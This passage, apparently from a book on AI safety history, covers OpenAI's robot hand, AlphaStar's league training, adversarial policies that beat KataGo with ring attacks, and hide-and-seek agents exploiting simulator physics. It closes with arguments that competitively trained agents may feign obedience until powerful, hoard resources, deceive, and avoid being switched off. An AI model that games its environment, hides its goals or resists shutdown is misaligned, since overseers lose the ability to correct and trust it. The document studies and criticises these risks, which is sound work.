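2. In half of its rounds, the program picks one property at random and fixes it at one end of its current range. Here it sets the cube to the largest size allowed so far and draws everything else from the usual ranges.
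3. It counts how many moves the hand completes before the episode ends.
4. After 240 such episodes, it takes the average. If this is 20 or more, the program raises the upper limit on λ by 0.02. If it is 10 or less, the program lowers the limit by 0.02. Otherwise the limit stays where it is.

The first increase allows cubes up to 57.2 mm wide. The lower limit moves in the same way, and after about fifty net steps in each direction, λ ranges from −1 to 1, giving cubes 49 to 66 mm wide. This was the range at the end of training, when gravity varied from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, compared with about 9.8 on Earth.

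ADR can vary only what the simulator contains. To imitate everything else, the team added a second network that interfered with the hand's movements. They tried training this network as an opponent, but giving it random weights in each episode worked better. They think varied interference mattered more than skilled interference.

After two weeks of training each on the block task, the controller trained with ADR reached a median of 11.5 targets on the real hand, and the one trained with hand-picked ranges reached a median of 1. More training helped further, and the longest run on the block reached a median of 42. For the Rubik's Cube, the team trained the controller for several months on 64 GPUs and about 29,000 processor cores, and it gained some 13,000 years of experience.

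### How often the hand solved the cube

An existing program, Kociemba's algorithm, worked out how to solve the puzzle. The hand only carried out the moves, either flipping the cube to bring a new face to the top or giving the top face a quarter turn.

To save labour, Akkaya and colleagues started with a solved cube and had the hand scramble it, which is as hard as solving it. Each controller had ten attempts at the same randomly chosen sequence of 43 steps: 26 quarter turns and 17 flips. No position of the cube needs more than 26 quarter turns to solve, and almost all need fewer. The team counted 22 steps as half the scramble, equivalent to solving a cube that needs 15 turns.

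| Controller | How it knew the angles of the faces | Half the scramble | Full scramble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked ranges, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, months of training | Sensors in the cube | 30% | 10% |
| ADR, best controller | Sensors in the cube | 60% | 20% |
| ADR, best controller | Cameras only | 20% | 0% |

The cube with sensors was a commercial "smart" cube that the team rebuilt to send its angles over Bluetooth. The hand never solved the full scramble with cameras alone.

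Ten attempts give only a rough idea of the true success rates. Two successes in ten are compatible with a rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. Another attempt failed at the last step, and if it had succeeded, the measured rate would have been 30% instead of 20%.

A small chance of failure at each step also adds up over a long task. If a hand completes each step 98% of the time, independently of the others, it gets through 22 steps in 64% of attempts (0.98²²) but 43 steps in only 42%. To finish 43 steps in 99% of attempts, it could fail only about once in 4,300 steps. Housework involves many more than 43 steps, and a household robot might drop something hot or breakable.

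The team also interfered with the hand's work by putting a rubber glove on it, tying fingers together, covering it with a blanket, and poking the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. The hand had not trained with any of these. Akkaya and colleagues report that it still managed "multiple" turns and flips in each case, but they did not measure how many. In its post, OpenAI makes the stronger claim that the hand could perform "most" of the turns and flips, but gives no numbers.

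The team measured the effect of damage in simulation, over 10,000 trials. Normally, the controller started more slowly and then settled at about four seconds a flip. When the researchers disabled a random joint partway through, it failed much more often at first, then partly recovered as its memory adjusted to the change. But it did worse than a controller whose joint had been broken from the beginning, perhaps because its memory had already adjusted to an undamaged hand.

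These impressive results don't show that the hand was safe. Akkaya and colleagues tested whether a person could stop it from working, but not whether it could injure anyone.

### What OpenAI said about safety

OpenAI said almost nothing about safety in this work. The 2018 paper describes the result as proof that reinforcement learning can solve real robotics problems. Neither the 2019 paper nor the post announcing it mentions the risks of AI. The team did limit the force of the motors, but they did so to keep the hand from breaking.

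The post comes closest to discussing safety in a passage on looking inside the network. The team sorted the activity in the controller's memory into six groups, and could tell from the strongest one whether the hand was about to flip the cube or turn its top face. OpenAI wrote that such understanding "becomes increasingly important as the networks grow in complexity". Knowing what a robot is about to do would be useful to anyone standing beside it, but OpenAI did not say so.

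The hand sat in a cage and handled one small object at a time, so the silence about safety is easy to defend for the hand itself. But OpenAI had set out to build a household robot, and in 2019 it still described the hand as laying the foundation for general-purpose robots, which makes the silence harder to defend. The hand's controller failed most often in its first few seconds, which would be a hazard in such robots, since they would work among people. OpenAI openly reported this weakness as a technical challenge.

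### The dispute over the publicity

Within days, critics attacked the accuracy of OpenAI's announcement. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had just published the book *Rebooting AI*, wrote on Twitter that the post was misleading and listed seven objections. According to Design News' *Rubik's Cube Solving Robot Hand Sparks Debate in the AI Community*, his main objection was that the hand relied on an algorithm that could already solve the cube. He thought the work was impressive but would have preferred a title about "manipulating" a cube. Other critics objected that the publicity obscured how often the hand failed.

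OpenAI had disclosed both facts in its post, which gives the 60% and 20% success rates near the top and names Kociemba's algorithm soon afterwards. In the paper, which came out before Marcus's list, OpenAI wrote that the problem was "about sensing and control, *not* finding the solution sequence". The computer seller Exxact defended OpenAI on these grounds and pointed out that Marcus had made the same objection three times in different words. The Next Web's *Why a robot that can solve Rubik's Cube one-handed* argued that Marcus was wrong about which part was harder, because writing a program that solves the puzzle is easier than building a hand that doesn't drop things.

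But OpenAI opened the post by announcing that it had trained "a pair of neural networks to solve the Rubik’s Cube", and many people read no further. Vicki Boykis, who writes the newsletter Normcore Tech, admitted she glanced at OpenAI's tweets for two seconds before sharing one.

The sensors are a better reason to call the post misleading. It gives the 60% and 20% success rates without saying that they came from a cube with sensors that measured its angles. It lists that cube among the "stepping stones" towards a regular one, so a reader would naturally assume that the rates were for the regular cube. Only readers of the paper could find out that they weren't, and that the hand's rates on the regular cube were 20% and 0%.

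In *Reinforcement learning helped robots solve Rubik’s Cube* (2019), TechTalks objected to another line in the post, which said that children need several years to gain the dexterity to solve a cube with one hand. The comparison suggests that the robot had something like human dexterity, but a child who can handle a cube can also do many other things. TechTalks asked how long the robot would need to learn to roll a pair of meditation balls. Another group had already taught a Shadow hand to do that with a different method, training on the robot itself, but OpenAI's controller would have needed new training.

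OpenAI kept the title, and the page now has a footnote explaining that the team concentrated on what is difficult for machines, "perception and dexterous manipulation", and left the choice of moves to the algorithm. Two years later an interviewer put a broader version of the complaint to Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who had led the robotics team. He denied that OpenAI chose projects for publicity and said it simply had people who were very good at presenting its work.

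None of the critics called the hand dangerous, but the dispute matters for safety because people outside a laboratory depend on its announcements to judge how fast AI is advancing. OpenAI's announcement made the hand sound closer to a household robot than it was. The system needed special sensors and still usually failed the hardest test.

### Why OpenAI closed the team

OpenAI closed the robotics team in October 2020 without announcing it. Zaremba mentioned the closure the following year in *What could make AI conscious?*, a Weights & Biases podcast interview. VentureBeat then reported it more widely in *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team*.

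His main reason was a shortage of data. He said that OpenAI's methods worked extremely well in data-rich fields, but that robotics was not one of them. *OpenAI abandons robotics research* (Oitzman, 2021) also reported that the team had expected to go very far with reinforcement learning and self-generated data. Zaremba had since come to believe that pre-training provided "100X cheaper IQ points". In pre-training, a model such as GPT-3 first learns to predict the next word in huge amounts of text, but robots had no comparable store of experience to learn from.

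He thought powerful video models might eventually fill the gap, but they would need far more computing than text models and might be too large to control a robot in real time. He preferred fields with one or two unsolved problems to fields with several. The decision had been hard for him, and he still believed in the team's approach. He said OpenAI would probably have continued if it had been a robotics company.

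Nothing Zaremba said suggests that caution also played a part in closing the team, although a robot can do physical harm and OpenAI's stated mission was safe AI. Earlier in the same conversation, he had talked at length about how competing AI systems might escape human control and threaten humanity's existence. But when the interviewer asked why he had closed the team, he talked about data, computing and what OpenAI needed "to build AGI". An OpenAI representative similarly said that the company expected faster progress from other approaches, such as RLHF.

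According to Zaremba, he closed the team because robotics had become a slow route to AGI, and OpenAI moved its effort to a faster one. He may have left out a concern about safety, but OpenAI presented itself as careful and had little reason to hide a cautious decision.

Zaremba thought that safety had shaped OpenAI's research. He said that OpenAI had discovered how much its models improved with scale partly through safety work, when people tried to predict what building AGI would take. That would trouble critics who worry that safety research speeds up capabilities. He also suggested that safety and capabilities "may be the same thing", because a company wants to control its models whether it is trying to protect people or sell a product. The robot hand could count as safety research under such a broad definition, since the team worked hard to make it reliable, but Zaremba didn't describe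 it that way.

The team's method, ADR, remained in use after the team disbanded. *EigenDEXplore* (2026) uses it to train a different robot hand to turn a large cube, widening the ranges of noise, delays and physical properties whenever the controller does well enough.

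## AlphaGo and AlphaStar: a claim of robustness and a concern about military use (2016–2019)

OpenAI said almost nothing about safety when it presented its robot hand. DeepMind, by contrast, said that the way it trained AlphaStar, its StarCraft II agent, might help make other AI systems safer. Later attacks on a Go program trained much like DeepMind's AlphaZero give some idea of how far that claim holds.

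### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 board and capture stones by surrounding them. No program can examine every possible continuation, so AlphaGo used neural networks to guide its search. Its policy network had learned from human games which moves to consider, and its value network estimated who would win from the resulting positions. The search method, Monte Carlo tree search, explored continuations one position at a time and focused mostly on the promising ones.

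In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, four games to one. In the game AlphaGo lost, Lee played a move the program had not predicted, and AlphaGo responded with a series of poor moves.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, learned only by playing against itself. Its network gives each move a probability and estimates the chance of winning. If the network gives a move a probability of 20%, but the look-ahead search spends 60% of its visits on that move, training pushes the probability towards 60%. The next search then starts from better suggestions. The network learns to estimate the chance of winning by predicting the result of each game. The same method worked for chess and shogi, the Japanese form of chess.

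### Learning StarCraft from people

In a one-on-one game of StarCraft II, each player gathers resources, builds a base and an army, and tries to destroy the opponent's buildings. Players choose one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, and can't see what the opponent is doing without sending units to look. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, Nature, October 2019) gives the number of possible choices at each step as about 10²⁶. The network in DeepMind's AlphaStar chose each action directly, instead of searching ahead as AlphaGo did.

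An agent that starts from random play would almost never find a good strategy in such a game. Even a competent agent can get stuck. If it has learned to fight with ground units and then tries aircraft, it will use them badly, lose, and go back to ground units without finding out what aircraft can do when used well.

DeepMind therefore began with imitation. The network learned to predict people's actions in 971,000 recorded games by the top 22% of players. DeepMind then trained it further on 16,000 games that very strong players had won. Imitation alone made it better than 84% of ranked players.

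Reinforcement learning came next, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training also penalized the agent for departing from the imitation network's choices and, in some games, rewarded it for following a strategy taken from a human game. In a simplified test, agents trained without any human data reached a rating of 149, compared with 1,540 for agents that used it in all these ways.

### What the league was meant to fix

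Plain self-play can go round in circles, as it does in rock-paper-scissors. Playing all earlier versions equally often prevents the circling but can leave an agent with a serious weakness. Suppose a pool of ten opponents contains eight that always play rock, one that always plays paper and one that always plays scissors. With 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, an agent that always plays paper earns on average

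(8 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 1 × (−1)) / 10 = 0.7

This looks like a strong agent, yet anyone who plays scissors will beat it every time.

DeepMind's solution was to train many agents together in a league and to make each main agent, the kind it meant to use, play more often against whoever beat it. If a main agent beats an opponent with probability x, its chance of meeting that opponent is proportional to

(1 − x)ᵖ

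where p is a setting that controls how strongly the league favours difficult opponents. Take p = 1 and count a draw as half a win. For the agent that always plays paper, each rock player has a weight of 0, the paper player 0.5 and the scissors player 1. The agent now meets scissors in two games out of three and paper in the rest, and its average falls from 0.7 to −0.67. Training will push it to play something else.

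This works only if the league contains a scissors player. DeepMind therefore added exploiters, agents that looked for weaknesses in the others:

| Type of agent | Whom it trains against | When it restarts from the imitation network |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent (three) | The latest main agents in 35% of games; otherwise mostly past players, chosen by difficulty | Never |
| Main exploiter (three) | The main agents and their earlier versions | Each time it adds a copy of itself to the league |
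| League exploiter (six) | All past players | After a quarter of the copies it adds |

An exploiter doesn't have to be good at StarCraft in general. DeepMind compared it to a friend who helps a player practise by exposing their flaws, without trying to beat everyone else. Restarting exploiters encourages them to look for new weaknesses instead of refining an old trick.

The twelve agents trained for 44 days, each on 32 of Google's AI chips, and produced almost 900 saved players for the league. In the simplified tests, adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824. Vinyals and colleagues also tested how well agents could still beat old opponents. Agents trained by plain self-play won only 46% of games against the earlier version that beat them most often, while agents that had also trained against past players won about 70%.

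The league still contained many cycles, in which three players beat each other as in rock, paper, scissors. Vinyals and colleagues counted around 3,000,000 cycles that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 that consisted entirely of main agents. The main agents had therefore mostly improved without cycling through strategies.

### Ten wins and a live defeat

The professionals first played an earlier version of AlphaStar. It had trained in a league that ran for 14 days, in which each agent had its own goal, such as beating a particular rival or building more of a certain unit. On 12 December 2018 it beat Dario "TLO" Wünsch 5–0, though he played Protoss and specialises in Zerg. A week later it beat Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, one of the world's best Protoss players, 5–0. DeepMind kept both results secret until a livestream on 24 January 2019.

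Scientific American reported that critics called the matches unfair. AlphaStar could see every visible part of the map at once, while a person has to move a camera. DeepMind pointed out that AlphaStar had averaged 277 actions a minute against MaNa's 390, and concluded that it had won through better decisions rather than faster ones.

Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, examined the players' fastest moments. MaNa was fastest early in the game, when switching back and forth between groups of units to little effect, while AlphaStar was fastest in battles. In every game it won against MaNa, AlphaStar reached roughly 500 or more actions a minute over five seconds, with perfect accuracy. Human professionals usually peaked at 200 to 350 in combat. Korzekwa thought AlphaStar had probably won through speed, but found this harder to prove than many critics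 assumed.

MaNa won a rematch during the livestream against a new version of AlphaStar that had to move a camera as he did. It had trained for only seven days, playing about 20 years' worth of StarCraft instead of up to 200, according to GamesBeat's *DeepMind’s AlphaStar AI sweeps StarCraft II pros in head-to-head match*.

*AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), a report on the website of MaNa's team, credits MaNa's win to careful scouting. AlphaStar had built a large force of Stalkers, and MaNa countered with an overpowering army of Immortals. He also harassed its base with a warp prism, a flying transport. One reader commented on the report that AlphaStar responded to the prism the same way every time, and that MaNa noticed and exploited this. In the LessWrong discussion of *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, another reader complained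 that AlphaStar chased the prism with three oracles, which can't shoot at flying units, when a single phoenix could have destroyed it.

These are spectators' accounts, but Korzekwa also describes a blatant failure to manage units sensibly. He suggests that the agent may not have learned to handle the camera, that it may have needed more training, or that every version may have had obvious flaws that MaNa took six games to find. He favours the first two explanations. If the third is right, the ten earlier wins are weak evidence of how AlphaStar would do against someone who had time to study it.

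DeepMind then limited AlphaStar to a camera view and 22 actions every five seconds, and trained it in the new league with exploiters to play all three races. That version played anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official online service, and was rated above 99.8% of ranked players. MaNa called its games compelling but said that, as a professional, he could "still spot some of the system’s weaknesses".

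### The claim about safe and robust AI

In the January post, DeepMind wrote that some of its training methods "may prove useful in the study of safe and robust AI". Professionals had always beaten StarCraft programs by finding inventive ways to provoke mistakes. DeepMind wrote that the league finds the approaches that are "most reliable and least likely to go wrong", and hoped the same idea would help in safety-critical fields such as energy, where a system must cope with rare and complicated situations.

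MaNa provoked this sort of mistake on the day the post appeared. The post reports his win but doesn't connect it with the claim. By October DeepMind had dropped the "may", writing that its techniques "will help further the safety and robustness of AI systems in general".

DeepMind had gathered some evidence of AlphaStar's robustness. As training went on, the main exploiters beat the main agents less often. The main agents also did better against 17 strategies that the team had kept out of the league, including an early attack with cannons. But all these opponents came from DeepMind's own training system, so they could expose only weaknesses that such a system could find.

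The Battle.net games don't supply the missing evidence, because AlphaStar's opponents did not know whom they were playing and so could not look for a weakness and come back to exploit it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these games "do not directly measure" how easily someone could exploit AlphaStar through repeated play. They stopped one round of testing early because players had worked out which account was AlphaStar's. OpenAI had let the public spend four days trying to exploit its Dota bots that April, and a similar trial would have tested DeepMind's claim much better.

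Even a perfect league would not correct a faulty reward function. In CoastRunners, for example, tougher training would only have made the boat better at circling the lagoon.

### How to beat a superhuman Go program

The best later evidence comes from Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play in the style of AlphaZero. They trained an opponent, called the adversary, solely to beat KataGo.

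The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When looking ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's next moves, but it had no access to the network's weights. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

Training the first adversary took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. The adversary won 99.9% of games by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. This worked only when KataGo did little or no searching. When Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing while its moves could still affect the result, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

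They trained a second adversary against the repaired program, using 14% as much computing as KataGo's training took. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured it. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until just before the capture. With 4,096 visits a move, enough to make it much stronger than any person, the original KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games. With ten million visits, which take over an hour a move on a good home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

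Yet the adversary was a terrible Go player and lost to human amateurs. It beat KataGo, which beats every human player, so the three formed a rock-paper-scissors circle at a level where many researchers had expected such circles to become rare.

People could also learn the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of his own against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players used the same kind of attack against several other leading Go programs.

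### Three attempts at defence

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against an updated KataGo using 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. First, they trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. Second, to test whether the type of network caused the weakness, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board step by step, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

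| Defence | New attack | Visits a move for the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 version | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the last attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
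| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from taking one back. All the other attacks are variations on the ring, which people find easy to defend against once someone explains it.

The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker won only 4% of games when the defender had 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing. Finding enough different attacks to train on was the difficult part, because the attacking side used 18 times as much computing as the defending side in the nine-round experiment.

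### What carries over to AlphaStar

These experiments show that a program can be far better than any person on average and still have a weakness that an amateur could avoid. AlphaStar's high rating therefore doesn't prove that it was robust either.

The KataGo results don't show that league training fails, because KataGo had no league. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the likely cause of KataGo's weakness, since a program trained that way only meets opponents that play as it does. This matches DeepMind's reason for building a league. Wang and colleagues suggest that AlphaStar's approach "may be more robust than self-play", though it requires more computing.

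The nine-round defence, which failed, comes closest to a test of AlphaStar's league, because its attackers played much the same role as the league's main exploiters. But it used one attacker at a time, each continuing from the last, while AlphaStar's exploiters trained in parallel and were repeatedly reset. AlphaStar had also learned from human games, which may have exposed it to tricks that self-play would miss.

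AlphaStar's own exploiters probably missed some weaknesses. A later paper, *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, describes new exploiters that are much better than AlphaStar's at finding weaknesses in the main agent and in the league as a whole. Outsiders could not easily check AlphaStar by repeating the KataGo attack, because the attack needs access to the trained network, and DeepMind published only game records and outlines of the code.

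DeepMind's January claim was reasonable because league training is still one of the more promising ideas for making agents robust, but the evidence did not fully support its October claim.

### A war game and the question of weapons

StarCraft is also a game about commanding armies. Fortune wrote in *Artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone at video game StarCraft 2* (2019) that such a game would seem to have obvious military applications. David Silver, one of AlphaStar's lead researchers, replied that the company's policy was never to help develop such applications. He added that the game's science-fiction elements made it too different from real warfare for AlphaStar to have any immediate, direct military use.

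The AI researcher Toby Walsh was more worried. In *Robots can outwit us on the virtual battlefield*, published in The Conversation, he used AlphaStar's success to argue against letting machines decide who lives or dies, because they lack empathy and compassion. He pointed out that Turkey planned to deploy, on its border with Syria, drones that would identify, track and kill people without human intervention. He also noted that AI scheduling tools had helped plan the build-up of forces before the Gulf War of the early 1990s. These examples show that armies wanted AI, but neither depended on anything like AlphaStar, so they are not evidence that DeepMind had supplied it.

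Silver was right about the agent, because AlphaStar needed an exact simulator and nearly a million recorded games, and no army has either for a real war. His answer is less convincing about the methods, which Vinyals and colleagues describe as general-purpose and suggest could matter for self-driving cars and robotics. If the methods are that widely useful, military planners may find uses for them too, and the policy would then be the main safeguard.

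DeepMind had made commitments of this kind before, starting with the military clause in its sale to Google. In July 2018 the company, along with Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman individually, signed a public Future of Life Institute pledge not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Silver's "never" went further than the pledge, which covered only weapons that choose and attack human targets without a person's decision. The military use that a StarCraft agent most readily brings to mind is software that helps officers plan a campaign, which the pledge did not cover.

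Google had published its own AI principles a month earlier, after employees protested against its work analysing drone footage for the Pentagon. The principles listed applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons and technology whose main purpose was to injure people. In February 2025 Google removed that list. Hassabis, by then head of Google DeepMind, co-wrote the post announcing the new principles. The post argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on AI that supports national security, among other aims.

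In the new principles, Google still promised human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, and the principles didn't cancel the pledge the founders had signed. But Google could now decide case by case on work it had previously ruled out. As with the ethics board, DeepMind's founders had made a promise about their technology that depended on its owner, Google.

### SIMA 2

Google DeepMind still trains agents in games. In November 2025 it presented SIMA 2 as a companion for people playing three-dimensional games. The agent sees the screen, controls a virtual keyboard and mouse, and uses Google's Gemini model to follow instructions and explain what it is doing. It can also practise in unfamiliar games, with Gemini setting tasks and scoring its attempts, so it needs less human data to improve. Google DeepMind called SIMA 2 a significant step towards AGI, with implications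 for robotics.

In the announcement, Google DeepMind treats the agent's ability to improve itself as a reason for care, rather than claiming, as in the AlphaStar posts, that the training method will make other systems safer. The company says the developers worked with its responsible-development team from the beginning. It gave early access only to a small group of academics and game developers so that it could learn more about the risks before a wider release.

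## Hide-and-seek, and the argument that competing agents are a dangerous route to AGI

OpenAI had been more optimistic than Google DeepMind about agents that improve themselves. In September 2019 it published research on agents that kept improving by playing hide-and-seek against each other. It hoped that such contests, in a richer environment, would one day produce very intelligent behaviour. Several researchers have since argued that this would be a dangerous way to build AGI, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said something similar.

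### The rules of the game

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes a game between one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated world with walls, rooms, movable boxes and ramps. An agent can move, grab objects, and lock them in place so that only its own team can unlock them. It sees only what is in front of it and in its line of sight. The seekers can't move at the start of each game, which gives the hiders time to run away or rearrange the objects.

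After that, every hider gets +1 at each step if all the hiders are out of sight, and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite. A game lasts 240 steps and the preparation takes up 96 of them, so 144 steps count. If the seekers have a hider in view for 44 of those, each hider earns

100 − 44 = 56

and each seeker earns −56. The reward doesn't mention boxes or ramps. The only other part of it is a penalty for going too far outside the play area.

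OpenAI trained the agents by self-play with PPO, on the system it had used for the Dota bots and the robot hand. Each agent had its own observations and memory. During training, the part of the network that predicts how a game will go also received information about objects and players hidden from the agent. This gave the agents better feedback on their moves, but no extra information when they chose them.

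### Six strategies

Suppose the hiders have learned to shut themselves in a room. The seekers now lose a point at every step. If a seeker happens to see a hider, its reward for that step rises from −1 to +1, and training makes the actions that led to the sighting more likely. Once the seekers can do this reliably, the hiders lose points instead and have to find a counter-strategy. Earlier that year, DeepMind researchers had called this process an autocurriculum, in which agents that adapt to each other create harder and harder tasks without anyone designing them.

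| Stage | What is new | Games played by then |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Hiders run away and seekers chase them | From early on |
| Shelters | Hiders close off a room or build a fort with boxes, and lock the boxes | About 25 million |
| Ramp use | Seekers push a ramp up to the shelter and climb over the wall | About 100 million |
| Ramp defence | Hiders lock the ramps far away before the seekers can move | About 110 million |
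| Box surfing | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter | About 380 million |
| Surf defence | Hiders lock every box before the seekers can move | Later still |

Baker and colleagues had expected ramp defence to be the last stage. They had overlooked that an agent moves by applying a force to itself, and that the simulator allows this even when the agent is standing on a box and holding it. The box then moves with the agent.

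As with Dota, scale mattered. OpenAI trained the network on batches of recent experience and tried several batch sizes. With the two smallest, 8,000 and 16,000, the agents never reached ramp defence in the number of games allowed. Batches larger than 32,000 saved a lot of time but hardly reduced the number of games needed.

To test whether competition was necessary, OpenAI also trained other agents in the same world with a reward for novelty. It counted the situations each agent had been in and rewarded the agent for reaching rare ones. The agents learned to move boxes around when the count covered only the boxes' positions, but they made less and less recognisably purposeful use of the objects when it covered everything the hide-and-seek agents could observe. OpenAI concluded that competition was the better way to produce skills that people would find useful.

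### Exploiting the simulator

Packt Hub's report on the experiment lists four ways the agents exploited the simulation, including box surfing. Before OpenAI added the penalty for leaving the play area, some hiders picked up a box and ran away with it forever. Other hiders exploited how the simulator handled contact between objects to push the ramps out of the world. Some seekers found that running at a wall with a ramp, at the right angle, launched them into the air.

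Unlike the boat in CoastRunners, which scored points without racing, these agents were playing hide-and-seek, and the flaws they exploited were in the simulated physics rather than the reward. OpenAI's account lists box surfing both as one of the six strategies and as an example of unintended behaviour, so whether a behaviour counted as an invention or an exploit depended partly on whether the researchers liked it. They presented the exploits as a practical difficulty, writing that building environments "is not easy", and didn't discuss what a more capable agent might find in a more complex environment.

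The paper's appendix describes how some hiders used the preparation time to trap the seekers, who could not yet move.

### Skills that did not travel

An agent that builds a shelter out of boxes seems to know something about boxes. To find out how much, Baker and colleagues took trained hide-and-seek agents and gave them five new tasks in the same simulated physics:

- watching boxes slide out of sight and remembering how many went each way
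- finding a box, locking it and returning to the starting point
- locking several boxes in the right order
- placing boxes on marked spots
- building a shelter around an object

They compared these agents with agents trained to seek novelty and agents with no prior training. The hide-and-seek agents did best on three of the five tasks: the two that involved locking and the one with marked spots. They did no better at building a shelter, the task that most resembles what hiders do in every game.

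OpenAI acknowledged that hide-and-seek training "does not drastically improve performance" on the new tasks. It wrote that the agents clearly had the skill to build shelters but couldn't use it in another setting with only a little extra training. It suspected that the network stored its skills in a tangled form that was hard to adapt, and expected more varied environments to help. The experiment didn't test that expectation, because all the training took place in one fairly simple world.

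### What OpenAI hoped for

In the conclusion of its post, as Tech Monitor quoted it that week, OpenAI said that such contests in a more open-ended and diverse environment "could lead to extremely complex and human-relevant behavior". In the introduction, it wrote "extremely complex and intelligent behavior". OpenAI based this hope on biological evolution, in which competition for food and mates produced human intelligence without anyone intending it.

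Baker and colleagues were more careful about the experiment itself. They called it a proof of concept and described the range of strategies in their game as "inherently bounded", since boxes and ramps allow only so many. The idea that agents could go from six strategies to human-like intelligence was therefore a guess about other environments. In its post, OpenAI did not discuss whether this was a desirable goal. The post's acknowledgements include Jeff Clune, who the next year co-wrote one of the first papers on the safety of such systems.

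### The case against this route, step by step

No single critic has made the whole argument, but it can be put together from several of them:

1. Competition rewards agents for seizing resources, forming alliances and deceiving opponents. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, wrote in 2020 about resources and alliances. Altman mentioned deception in 2023.
2. The agents learn from a score that nobody cares about for its own sake, and not from anything a person has told them to do. Ngo made this point about the reward, and Altman drew the contrast with instructions.
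3. Open-ended training has no planned ceiling, and its designers can't predict what will come out of it. Adrien Ecoffet, Jeff Clune and Joel Lehman argued in 2020 that this makes such systems harder to control.
4. Later training on useful work may leave the agents' motives in place. This is also Ngo's argument.
5. A capable agent with the wrong goals has reasons to hide them and to avoid being switched off. Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, and his co-authors made this case in 2025.

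If all five hold, a developer who built AGI by letting agents compete in a rich simulated world would probably get something intelligent, ambitious and good at appearing obedient.

#### Motives picked up in training

Ngo (2020), in *Multi-agent safety*, imagines agents that compete for virtual food. To get more of it, they might work out the physics of their world, invent ways of communicating, or form coalitions. Researchers would want those skills and would not care how much food the agents collected. But such skills are hard to recognise and reward directly, so Ngo expects researchers to keep using rewards that matter little in themselves but make agents compete.

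He then imagined someone training such an agent to run a company. The agent already wants resources, because having more of them nearly always helped in the simulation, but the new training penalises it for hoarding. It could lose the desire for resources, or it could reason that the best way to get them in the long run is to behave well until it has more power. In either case it would look like a good chief executive. Ngo thought the second outcome more likely, because it takes only one extra inference, while the first requires removing a goal that very long training had reinforced.

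Ngo proposed putting human instructions into the simulated world, with large rewards for obeying them. The instructions should often go against what the agents already wanted, so that obedience didn't simply coincide with getting more food. A reader objected that an agent might learn to obey because obedience helped it survive, which would be the same problem again. Ngo agreed that this was a concern, but hoped it would help to introduce the instructions early, perhaps a fifth of the way through training instead of at the very end. Another reader pointed out that if everyone obeyed a voice from the sky, an agent could get food by climbing a tree and imitating the voice.

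Ngo's argument depends on an analogy with evolution, and nobody has trained an agent of the sort he describes, but a small experiment supports part of it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) cites work from 2022 in which an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level. The agent had learned a different goal from the intended one even though the reward was correct.

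#### No planned ceiling

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, discuss open-ended search, which means setting up conditions for a system to keep inventing new things. They distinguish what the designer wants, what the algorithm rewards, and what the resulting agents come to want. The first two are close in ordinary machine learning, where someone who wants an accurate image classifier rewards accuracy, but they can differ greatly in open-ended search. Evolution, for example, rewarded survival and reproduction, which have no obvious connection with intelligence. The humans it produced want things like sweet food, which once helped them survive but now often makes them ill.

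This makes the designer more like an economic regulator than an engineer. Ecoffet and colleagues show that such interventions can go very badly. Australia released cane toads to control a pest, but the toads left the pest alone and devastated the local wildlife. They also point out that breeders turned wolves into dogs, and that others made foxes tame in only 30 generations. The products of an open-ended process can therefore sometimes be shaped afterwards, which counts against Ngo's pessimism about later training. However, the wolves and foxes could not work out which traits the breeders wanted and fake them.

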